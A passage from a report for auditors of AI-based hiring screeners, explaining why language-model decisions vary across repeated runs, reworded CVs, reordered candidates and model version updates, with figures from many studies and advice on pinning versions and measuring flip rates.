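The first cause is the deliberate randomness that temperature controls. The model gives each possible next word a raw score *y*, then picks a word at random with probability proportional to *e*^(*y*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose only "interview" and "reject" are plausible, and the raw score for "interview" is higher by 1. The model picks "interview" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always at 0.1.

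A low temperature helps much less when the scores are nearly equal. If they differ by only 0.01, the split at a temperature of 0.1 is still about 52 to 48. One different word early in an answer can also change the reasoning that follows.

The scores can change slightly between runs even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring option instead of choosing partly by chance. This happens because computers round the results of arithmetic, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

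A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for each word. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up these additions, which can change the result. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab as saying that the output of nearly all such services varies because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". People often blame the variation on the parallel parts of a graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this explanation is incomplete, since the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result a thousand times in a row.

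An applicant's result can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran 1,319 maths problems at temperature zero and changed only the load on the server. The answer changed on 33 problems, or 2.5%. An assessor who tests at night, when the service is quiet, may therefore see less variation than applicants do during the day.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the model's sequence of random choices, doesn't guarantee the same answer each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls how the model samples words but not how the server does its arithmetic. Many services also save and reuse the computation for text that prompts share, such as the instructions a screener uses for every CV. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that this reuse can change answers even when each request runs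 alone. But when Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own machines without any such optimisations, its answers were identical every time.

### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

Batch-invariant inference removes the effect of other people's requests by having the server do the additions for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. The same input then gives the same output at temperature zero, or with a fixed seed and suitable sampling software.

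Making output repeatable slows servers down, because they choose different calculation methods for different batches to work faster. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needed repeatable output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports a loss of up to 74%. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source serving programs, now have optional repeatable modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode. Xin and colleagues found that the two modes took about 1.6 to 10 times as long per word as the standard settings.

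That penalty is shrinking. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. It keeps the fast methods but stops the batch from influencing which one the server uses. An organisation that runs its own model could accept that slowdown for hiring decisions, so speed is becoming a weak excuse for not using such a system. However, the guarantee holds only for a fixed combination of hardware, software and settings, and a customer of a hosted model can't switch the feature on unless the provider offers it.

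Repeatable output also makes a decision easier to investigate, because a reviewer can run the case again and get the result the applicant got. But it doesn't make a borderline decision better justified. If "interview" and "reject" are almost tied, a rounding error still decides between them in a batch-invariant system, though it is the same error every time.

### How often models change their answers

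Answers change most often in hard cases. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used a model to summarise 500 US appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. Each summary gave the facts and the best argument for each side. They then asked three models which party should win each case, repeating the question 20 times at temperature zero.

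Claude 3.5 gave at least one conflicting answer on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which ran at a fixed temperature of 1, gave conflicting answers on 14 of a smaller set of 50 questions. All four models date from 2024. These figures include every question with any disagreement, so one that split 19 to 1 counts the same as one that split 10 to 10. The flip rates would be lower.

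A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. This makes the instability hard to catch by reading, since a reviewer who sees only one answer will find a reasonable case for it.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied a different decision, whether a model refuses a harmful request. Four small open models answered 876 such requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and a second model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once for 18–28% of requests. It changed for 5–12% over five runs at a temperature of 0, and for 13–24% at a temperature of 1. Unstable cases were concentrated where the rules are unclear. Requests for copyrighted text were unstable far more often than requests about self-harm.

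Part of the variation came from the labelling. One of the models, Qwen 2.5, gave exactly the same answer in all five runs at temperature zero for 154 requests, yet the labelling model gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. Any organisation that uses a second model to turn free text into a decision has this source of noise, and should measure it by labelling the same text repeatedly.

Newer models do much better on simple tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, ran 544 elementary questions six times each on 18 models with the providers' default settings. They report how often at least one of four runs is right and how often all four are. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of questions with a mixture of right and wrong answers in four runs:

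| Model | Right on a single run | Mixed results in four runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 3.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 6.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 31.0% |

An employer with 50,000 CVs might choose the smaller models lower in the table to save money. But these percentages don't carry over directly to hiring. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that earlier models had sometimes failed, and more than half of them involve an image. On the other hand, every question has a clear right answer, while many applicants are borderline.

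Grading written answers against set criteria is closer to what a screener does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, the System One decision model in Priest's study, on this task. Over five runs, about 3% of its verdicts on one set of answers changed at least once. A language model called Luna judged 82 items twice, and its verdict changed on 11 of them (13%). The Luna figure comes from a small spot check on other material, so it doesn't show that decision models are steadier in general.

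### How a reassuring result can mislead

A few runs will miss a lot of instability. If a system rejects a CV on one run in ten, three runs will all agree 73% of the time. Ten acceptances in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rejection rate of up to 26%. Running each of many CVs twice can give a sound estimate of the average flip rate, but not of the rate for any one applicant.

Larsen found that a single run matched the majority label from all 20 runs for 92.5% of requests on one model, and that three runs raised this to 95.1%. These figures measure only how often a small sample finds the majority label, so they do not show that a few runs are sufficient. A run can match the majority even when the 20 runs split 11 to 9.

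Caching can make a model's decisions look perfectly repeatable even if they aren't. Some software stores a model's answer and returns it when the same input comes again, so repeated runs test the model only once. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) turned off caching before measuring the repeatability of models used as judges. An assessor should do the same and check that each run generated a new answer. If the deployed system itself returns stored answers, the assessor should test it with the cache on and off, because the cache gives the same answer to an applicant who resubmits an identical file but does not ensure that two applicants with equivalent files get the same answer.

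The measured flip rate depends heavily on which cases are tested. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are near the cut-off and have a flip rate of 40%, while the rest never flip. The overall flip rate is 2%, but testing only clear cases would give 0%, and testing only borderline ones would give 40%. The assessor needs a sample that resembles the real applicants, with results for borderline cases reported separately.

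An average flip rate can hide much higher rates on particular questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average of about 14% for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, but 56% on one question, which is about what coin tosses would give. An assessor also cannot reuse a list of unstable cases from another model, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that instability on a question correlated only weakly between models, at 0.12 to 0.18.

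Decisions can also match across runs when the scores are close to the threshold. Jev's verdicts were mostly steady, but its probabilities were identical in all five runs for only 4% to 36% of items, depending on how the question was asked. Verdicts changed only on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. A CV that scores 6.1, 6.2 and 6.1 against a cut-off of 6 passes all three times, but only narrowly. An assessor who keeps the scores can count how many applicants are within one or two SEMs of the cut-off.

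Finally, running the same case again can't show whether a model is sensitive to something the test holds fixed. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that scored above 0.95 for repeatability but strongly favoured answers based on their position. An employer that always listed candidates in the same order could run either model many times and see almost no sign of this bias.

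## Rewording the case and reordering the options

Repeated runs keep the input fixed, but real inputs differ in ways that shouldn't affect a decision. Two applicants may describe the same experience in different words, and the same candidates can be listed in different orders. An assessor can test whether these differences affect decisions by changing only the wording or only the order and counting how many decisions change. Rewording takes more care than reordering because it can alter the facts of the case.

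### How to test rewording

The assessor takes a sample of real cases and produces several new versions of each, usually with a language model. Someone checks every version against the original and discards any that adds, omits or changes a fact. The system then decides each remaining version at least twice. The assessor compares the flip rate between versions with the flip rate between repeated runs of the same version.

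The comparison matters because some decisions would have changed even without the rewording. Suppose a system passes a CV on 90% of runs with the original wording and on 50% of runs with a rewrite. A run of the original and a run of the rewrite will disagree half the time. But two runs of the original disagree 18% of the time and two runs of the rewrite disagree 50% of the time, an average of 34%. The rewording accounts for only the remaining 16 percentage points.

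In general, if the pass rates under the two wordings are *p* and *q*, the excess is the square of the difference between them:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

The flip rate can understate the effect of rewording because it rises only by the square of the change in the pass rate. If a rewrite lowers an applicant's pass rate from 60% to 40%, the applicant loses a third of their chance of an interview, but the flip rate rises only from 48% between runs of the same wording to 52% between runs of different wordings. The assessor should therefore report the pass rate under each wording as well as the flip rate.

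A raw flip rate can also make the wrong model look unstable under rewording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests models that label content as safe or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts under each kind of rewrite, which would have made it look like the least stable of the four models. But it changed 6.8% of its verdicts without any rewrite, and the pooled excess of 1.1 points was not statistically significant, although another comparison in the paper did find an effect for this model. Claude Haiku almost never changed its verdict on a plain repeat, so nearly all its flips came from the rewriting.

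### Instructions and cases

An employer or its vendor writes the instructions and can keep them the same for everyone, but it cannot keep the wording of CVs the same, because applicants write their own.

The same flip rate therefore means different things for instructions and for CVs. A 10% flip rate from rewording the instructions shows how many decisions depend on a drafting choice and could change when someone edits the prompt, but every applicant in the original round still faced the same instructions. If rewording the CV changes 10% of decisions, people with equal records are already getting different outcomes, and version pinning won't help them. An assessor should report the two figures separately.

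In hiring, there is some evidence that rewording the instructions has little effect on average results. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, choose between two CVs at a time, and got similar results with three wordings of the instructions. However, those results are rates over many pairs, so individual choices may still have changed.

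Language models now do much of the rewording of CVs. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tests whether a screening model favours text it wrote itself. The model sees two summaries of the same candidate, one written by a person and one by the model, and picks one. The comparison is realistic, but the summaries can differ in content as well as style. The model writes its summary from the full CV but sees only the two summaries when it chooses, so its own could win because it mentions a real achievement that the person left out.

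### Checking that the facts survived

If a rewrite turns "led a team of five" into "worked in a team of five", a changed decision may be perfectly reasonable. Researchers have tried several ways to catch this:

- **Fixed rules.** Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, used a program that rejected a reworded CV if a required fact was missing or a new job-relevant skill had appeared. It accepted 505 of 510 versions. Rules like these are quick and repeatable, but they could miss a subtle change such as "led" becoming "helped to lead".
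- **Models as checkers.** Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, kept a reworded question only if one model judged that it asked for the same information and another found that each version implied the other. They also discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, because near-copies would make a system look stable. People then checked about 1,250 pairs, with agreement of 92–98% depending on the dataset.
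- **Human review.** Castleman and colleagues read 80 of their generated pairs of CVs, including 26 reworded ones, and removed four with minor errors. After this and a filter for trivial edits, their main measure moved by at most 0.03 for any model.

Even a good check leaves some uncertainty. If 4% of the rewrites change a relevant fact, those rewrites alone could account for a flip rate a few points above the repeat baseline. Checkers also disagree about what counts as a change. Priest had consumer complaints rewritten in different styles and asked two models to look for material changes of fact. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, but only 1.8% were flagged by both.

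Priest also gave the checkers versions with deliberately altered facts, and they caught 98–99% of them. An assessor can repeat this test with little effort, and should, because a checker that misses planted errors is no use. The assessor should then recalculate the flip rate without the flagged versions. In Priest's data, the instability remained after those versions were removed.

Some rewordings keep every fact but change the emphasis. "Finished nine projects out of ten on time" and "finished one project out of ten late" describe the same record. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested this by presenting the same odds as gains or as losses. Across seven models, the recommendation changed category in 22% to 63% of cases, including 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a follow-up with three of the models, recommendations changed more between framings than between repeated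 runs of one framing. Counting such pairs as equivalent is a judgement, so an assessor should say which kinds of rewording the test included.

### Two studies with very different results

Chen and Xiao measured how much the presentation of a CV matters. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of jobs and the skills they need, and invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each, making 102 profiles. They wrote each profile as a CV in bullet points and then made four other versions, one with padding, one with paragraphs instead of bullets, one with AI-style polish, and one with imitations of the damage that software can do when it extracts text from a file.

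Each model scored every CV separately, and the candidate with the higher score won the comparison. The researchers then checked whether the winner changed when both CVs in a pair were presented in the new way. Llama-3.1-8B was the most valid model, in that it most often gave the higher score to the candidate designed to be stronger (78% of the time), but it still reversed 29.6% of pairwise decisions. Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%, and rates across all models ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%.

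For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, extraction damage changed the most decisions (47%) and padding the fewest (25%). Applicants usually can't see extraction damage, so they can't correct it.

The study tested only small, open language models, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It provides no direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

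In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested larger models and found much less change. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, and had doctors review them. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. In each dilemma, they picked out the phrases that bear on medical values, such as what the patient wants, and reworded one phrase at a time, changing 20% to 100% of its words. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then decided each version ten times.

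On average, fewer than 9% of runs on the reworded cases departed from the model's usual decision, compared with 3% when the researchers reran the original cases. Their test detected no difference between the two sets of results (*p* = 0.58).

The wording may still have had an effect, because the test compares ranks and can miss a rewrite that makes a large difference in only a few cases. The researchers also reversed the meaning of a phrase, for instance by having the patient prefer the other treatment, and only 23% of runs departed from the usual decision. The models may therefore be steady under rewording partly because they give those phrases little weight.

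### What may explain the difference

No study has varied the differences between these two one at a time, but several probably matter.

The models are an obvious possible explanation, though size is only part of it. *SecJev* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained small decision models on computer security tasks, then reworded the questions while keeping the evidence the same. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, gave the same answer 95.4% of the time. Training for the task may have helped, and many of the questions have clear answers. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) also found that size didn't explain stability well across five models. Llama 3 70B was among the more sensitive, despite being far larger than any model in the résumé study.

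The two studies also changed the text in different ways. Chen and Xiao altered the presentation of the whole CV, sometimes damaging its layout, while Chandak and colleagues replaced one phrase in an otherwise identical case.

The résumé study also compares candidates whose scores may be very close, so a one-point change can reverse the result. Of the 15 possible pairs for each job, three match candidates with the same level of qualification. The medical cases were close for doctors, who gave neither option more than 70% support in 24 of the 50, but not for the models, which typically gave the same answer in at least nine out of ten runs on about 82% of cases. Whether a small change reverses a decision depends on how close the case is to the point where the model would switch answers, and human disagreement is a poor predictor of that.

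Finally, the two studies count changes differently. In the résumé study, a pair can have three results (A higher, B higher, or a tie), so moving from a tie to a one-point lead counts as a flip. The medical study counts single runs that depart from the usual decision. If 3% of original runs and 9% of reworded runs depart from it, an original run and a reworded run will disagree at most 12% of the time. That is still well below 29.6%, but the gap is smaller than the one between the headline figures. The résumé study doesn't report repeat runs with unchanged wording either, so some of its flips may be ordinary noise.

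An employer that screens with a current frontier model has no reason to expect a 30% flip rate, but it can't assume the medical result applies to hiring. To measure its own rate, it needs to reword its applicants' CVs and run them through its own system.

### How to test order

Order tests are simpler. The assessor runs each case, swaps the options, and runs it again. The assessor then has to match each answer to the option it refers to before counting how often the decision changes.

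Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, asked Laya, an open System One decision model, which group in a short text used drugs, though the text didn't say. Laya chose option A both when it was "poor people" and when it was "rich people." Someone who compared only the letters would record a stable answer, although the model had named a different group each time.

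Assessors also need a rule for counting ties. Suppose an assessor shows a model 100 pairs of candidates in both orders and lets it declare a tie. The model picks the same person both times in 60 pairs and declares a tie both times in 10. In 18 pairs it declares a tie in only one order, and in 12 it picks a different person after the swap. The flip rate is 12% if only complete reversals count, or 30% if any change counts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) recommends naming each of these outcomes separately, and an assessor should report both figures.

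Without a tie option, a model has to choose even between equal candidates, and their order may determine which one it picks. In the same paper, four models chose the better of two summaries, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's choices and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. Allowing ties doesn't fully solve this, since Castleman and colleagues found that models often chose between equally qualified candidates even when they could abstain.

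Longer lists have too many possible orders to test them all. Four candidates can appear in 24 orders, but ten can appear in more than 3.6 million. A practical compromise is to rotate the list so that each candidate appears once in every position, which takes ten runs for ten candidates. Shuffling the list once for each decision needs only one run and spreads any advantage fairly over many decisions. But it can't show how many decisions depend on position, and it doesn't help an applicant who was listed in an unfavorable position.

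### Order effects in decision models

Mozo Quesada and colleagues ran this test, collecting about 1.6 million decisions from 12 models. One part used a standard set of questions about social groups, each with three possible answers, including one such as "can't answer". They swapped the first two answers and left the third in place.

| Model | Type | Answers that changed, lowest to highest by topic |
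|---|---|---|
| Von | Decision model | 0.0% |
| Jev | Decision model | 0.1–2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | General language model | 2.5–6.4% |
| Clef | Decision model | 5.4–9.5% |
| Nimble-9B | Decision model | 13.2–25.2% |
| Laya | Decision model | 22.2–32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General language model | 40.2–67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | General language model | 38.3–72.6% |

Ordinary noise can't explain the high figures. Repeating the test on most configurations changed only 0.52% of answers overall. The noisiest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, changed at most 4.2% of its answers.

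Von scored zero because it is designed to process the options in a way that doesn't depend on their order. This shows that a developer can remove the problem, at least for questions of this kind. Jev's low rate is less informative because it chose "can't answer" on 99.5% of the questions that the text didn't settle, which left few answers that could flip. A hiring system that has to choose "interview" or "reject" couldn't avoid deciding in this way.

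Qwen3.5-9B, the only model the researchers could compare with and without written reasoning, was less stable with it. The model changed 40–67% of its answers with reasoning switched on, compared with 18–27% with it off.

Yes-or-no questions can hide an even stronger position effect. In one test, models read two sentences and were asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2. Qwen3.5-9B identified the stereotypical sentence with a probability of 1.000 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second, because the model answered "yes" almost every time. The average of the two is close to 0.5, which looks like neutrality. An assessor who used only one order would have found either near-perfect detection or near-total failure. Von's probability also moved by 0.15 when the sentences swapped places.

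The same danger applies to a screener that uses the question "Is candidate 1 stronger than candidate 2?" The assessor should swap the candidates and check that a "yes" changes to "no", because a second "yes" would contradict the first.

A model's answers can depend on the options' labels as well as their order. Mozo Quesada and colleagues kept the options in place and swapped only the letters A and B. On one topic, this changed 7.5% of Clef's answers, while swapping the options themselves changed 9.5%, so most of Clef's instability seems to come from the letters. For Laya, the figures were 8.7% and 28.8%, so position matters more. The researchers also cite a test by Rafe and Das in which swapping "yes" and "no" changed about half of Jev's answers. A low flip rate for reordered options therefore doesn't show that a model's answers are stable under other changes to how the options are presented.

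### Order effects in hiring

The closest evidence to a real shortlist is from *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026). The researchers built 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India by removing required qualifications from basic CVs or adding preferred ones. Each pair of CVs therefore had an intended winner, and experts agreed with it in about 80% of judgements. Four recent open-weight models then compared the CVs.

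All four models picked the stronger of two candidates more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger candidate came first, those two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that a weaker candidate in second place was more likely to win, but this doesn't follow from the percentage alone, because the models could also declare a tie.

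The researchers also gave the models lists of four candidates in all 24 possible orders. The strongest candidate was still the most likely to win, but its chances were best when it was listed last and fell as it moved up the list.

Position bias can also favour earlier options. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many recommendation systems give a matching CV a higher score when it is near the start of the list. An assessor therefore has to measure the direction of the bias in each system before correcting for it.

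That paper also proposes using the bias. A simpler program first compares the CVs with the job description and puts the likely matches at the top, where the language model favours them. This may improve average results, but it is a questionable remedy for hiring, because a good candidate whom the simpler program underrates is also placed lower in the list that the language model sees.

Scoring each CV on its own, as Chen and Xiao did, avoids order effects between candidates. If an employer wants direct comparisons, the model's probabilities can help to find those whose result may change with the order. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Jev choose between the two answers in each of 1,850 pairs, in both orders. Reversing the order changed 95 choices (5.1%), only three of which had a probability of 0.9 or more. An employer could send low-confidence comparisons to a person,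 but would first have to check that the pattern holds for its own CVs.

### Steady accuracy and changing answers

Accuracy can hold steady while individual decisions change, as in the earlier example of 1,000 applications. This happened in the security study when Chen and colleagues reworded 1,400 questions for their 9-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy went from 90.71% to 90.64%, a net loss of one correct answer, but 50 answers changed. Rewording introduced 25 errors and corrected 24, and the remaining change replaced one wrong answer with another.

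The effect was stronger on one task, where the model had to classify whether someone had manipulated a message sent by a vehicle. Accuracy changed by only one percentage point after the rewording, but just 77 of the 100 answers stayed the same. Because the questions were yes-or-no, the other 23 must have split 12 to 11 between new errors and corrections.

Judged by accuracy alone, this task would have looked stable. A vendor that says "we tested several prompts and performance was unaffected" may be reporting this kind of average. The assessor should ask for the decision on each case under each prompt, which the vendor must already have from calculating the accuracy.

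### Whether crude scoring creates the instability

Some researchers argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored rather than from the models. A model might answer "B", "option B" or the full text of option B, depending on how the prompt is worded. If a simple scoring program recognises only the first form, it marks the others as wrong, and the model's decision seems to have changed when it hasn't.

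*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 wordings of the instructions. It compared common automatic scoring methods with scoring by a language model, which checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The choice of scoring method sometimes made a large difference. On one set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings under the usual method, which compares the probabilities of the options instead of scoring a written answer. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under that method and about half a point when a language model did the scoring.

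This is strong evidence that poor scoring inflated some earlier results, and an assessor should distrust large accuracy swings measured by exact text matching. But it mostly concerns average accuracy. Hua and colleagues also had people, rather than a scoring program, grade a sample of answers. For 73% of the questions, people gave the same grade under all 12 wordings. For the other 27%, the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. On a set of very hard science questions, the grade stayed the same for only 52%.

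Those figures count any disagreement among the 12 answers, so the flip rates would be lower. They also come from only two old models, Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini. Still, better scoring didn't eliminate the instability.

Faghih and colleagues also tested 13 models, again older ones. The models answered in their own words, and the grading treated equivalent answers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. Changing the wording typically moved average accuracy by 0 to 5%. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the grade under the original wording differed from the most common grade across all versions.

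Scoring errors also cannot explain the order effects in the System One audit, because a model like Laya chooses from a fixed list and produces no free text to misread. Chandak and colleagues likewise restricted the models to two fixed answers in their rewording test. Scoring errors therefore explain much of the variation in benchmark scores, but not the changed decisions in tests like these.

In a deployed system, a parsing error still changes the outcome for the person affected. The assessor should therefore keep the model's full answers and have someone read the ones behind each changed decision. If the answers mean the same thing and only the recorded values differ, the organisation can fix the parsing without changing the model.

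## Pinning the version, detecting updates and deciding when to reassess

Repeated runs, rewording and reordering all test one version of a system, but few systems stay at one version for long. Providers retire models, vendors edit instructions and hosting companies reconfigure their servers. An organisation can limit these changes by pinning the version, and catch many of the rest by rerunning a fixed set of cases on a schedule.

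### What to hold fixed

The model is only one of the parts that an assessor has to record.

| Part of the system | What to record | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full name of the snapshot | An alias moves to a newer snapshot |
| Instructions | Complete text, including anything the vendor adds | Someone edits a line |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, limit on answer length | The provider changes a default |
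| Retrieved documents | A copy of what the system looked up for each case | Someone updates a hiring policy |
| Answer parser | Software version | A fix changes how it reads unusual answers |
| Threshold | Cut-off, and the rule for ties | A manager raises the cut-off |
| Serving provider | Company, platform and API version | The vendor moves to a cheaper host |

Retrieved documents are texts, such as a job description, that the software looks up and adds to the prompt. An API is the interface through which an organisation's software sends requests to the model.

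The organisation should save these details with each decision, not just once. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of bias in investment decisions, recommends recording the model version for every response. If an applicant complains in November about a decision from June, the record shows which version was in use.

The organisation can't fix every setting. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of October 21, 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting, and earlier API versions reject any unusual temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models. An assessor who tries to test a current Claude model at temperature zero will get an error.

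The organisation also needs its own copies of everything. For example, OpenAI scheduled its stored-prompt feature and evaluation tool to close on November 30, 2026, so customers who kept their only copies of instructions or test cases there had to move them.

### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

A model's name doesn't always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias, so an assessor has to check the provider's documentation. OpenAI lists "gpt-5" next to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the dated name is the snapshot. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) explains that for the Claude 4.6 models, the undated name is itself the snapshot and no dated one exists. The paper quotes Anthropic's promise that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". An organisation that uses an alias should follow the provider's list of updates, such as OpenAI's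 *Changelog*.

A snapshot stays available only until the provider retires it. These are some recent and upcoming retirements:

| Snapshot | Shutdown | Time since the date in its name | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano (March 2026) | April 1, 2027 | 12 months | 6 months |
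| Claude Haiku 3 (March 2024) | April 20, 2026 | 25 months | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | January 22, 2027 | 15 months | 2 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models and, according to its support pages, has deprecated most models about a year after release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, though it gave only three months for GPT-4o. It may give only two weeks for preview models. When OpenAI shuts down a model, the versions that customers have trained from it shut down too. Amazon and Google can set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate on their cloud platforms.

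With lifespans this short, annual audits in New York will often cover a different model each year. California's privacy rules allow three years between scheduled reviews, which is longer than any model in the table lasted.

Requests to a retired model fail, so an organisation that calls the model directly will notice. An employer that buys a finished screening tool may not notice, because the vendor can switch to the replacement model without visibly changing the product.

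### How much decisions change between versions

In the best-known study of changing models, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version twice and found disagreement of 2.8% and 7.0%, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts. Because they knew they were comparing different versions, their study is evidence that updates change answers but doesn't show that a snapshot drifts.

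*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) finds that the effect of an update depends heavily on the prompt. It compares human grades of how relevant a passage is to a search query with grades from successive versions of several models. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini with a simple prompt, 28.0% of judgements went from right to wrong. With a prompt that made the model work through a list of questions, only 11.5% did, and overall accuracy rose.

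The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but its other figures imply a bigger loss. GPT-4o mini was right on 56–60% of judgements, and accuracy fell by 20 to 22 percentage points. Losing 28% of the correct judgements would lower accuracy by at most about 17 points. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all judgements, so nearly half of the correct ones were lost.

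Small updates did much less damage. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of judgements from right to wrong under the simple prompt. Yu and colleagues also ran the Gemini Flash models three times each, and accuracy barely changed between runs. Noise therefore can't explain the large changes in accuracy, though individual judgements may still have varied.

An update can also make a model far stricter. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 research papers after being told that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen papers went from accept to reject, and none went the other way. Changes to the instructions or the surrounding software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The sample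 is small, but an employer that kept its old cut-off through a similar update could go from interviewing nearly all applicants to interviewing few of them.

The direction of a bias can change too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models as résumé screeners, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. The bias in older models favoured white applicants. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no detectable racial gap or a gap of up to 3 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. An employer relying on an old audit could therefore be watching for harm to the wrong group.

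*Auditing a Moving Target* argues that organisations should audit whole classes of models, because bias belongs to the class and persists, while evidence from auditing one model expires with that model. A class audit might show that some bias is likely, but given the reversal in hiring, it's hard to see how an employer could use it to identify which applicants its current screener disadvantages.

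### Changes under an unchanged name

*Auditing a Moving Target* also tested whether results hold when a model's name stays the same. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The study repeated this three times over 13 months. The same model, called by the same name a year later, had a significantly different pattern of bias. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a similar result for an alias. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

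Changes under a pinned name are harder to prove. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* reports that one component of a Claude model's bias halved under a fixed name while a related component stayed exactly the same. The amount of reasoning the model did before answering had also changed. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because a customer can't control the provider's servers.

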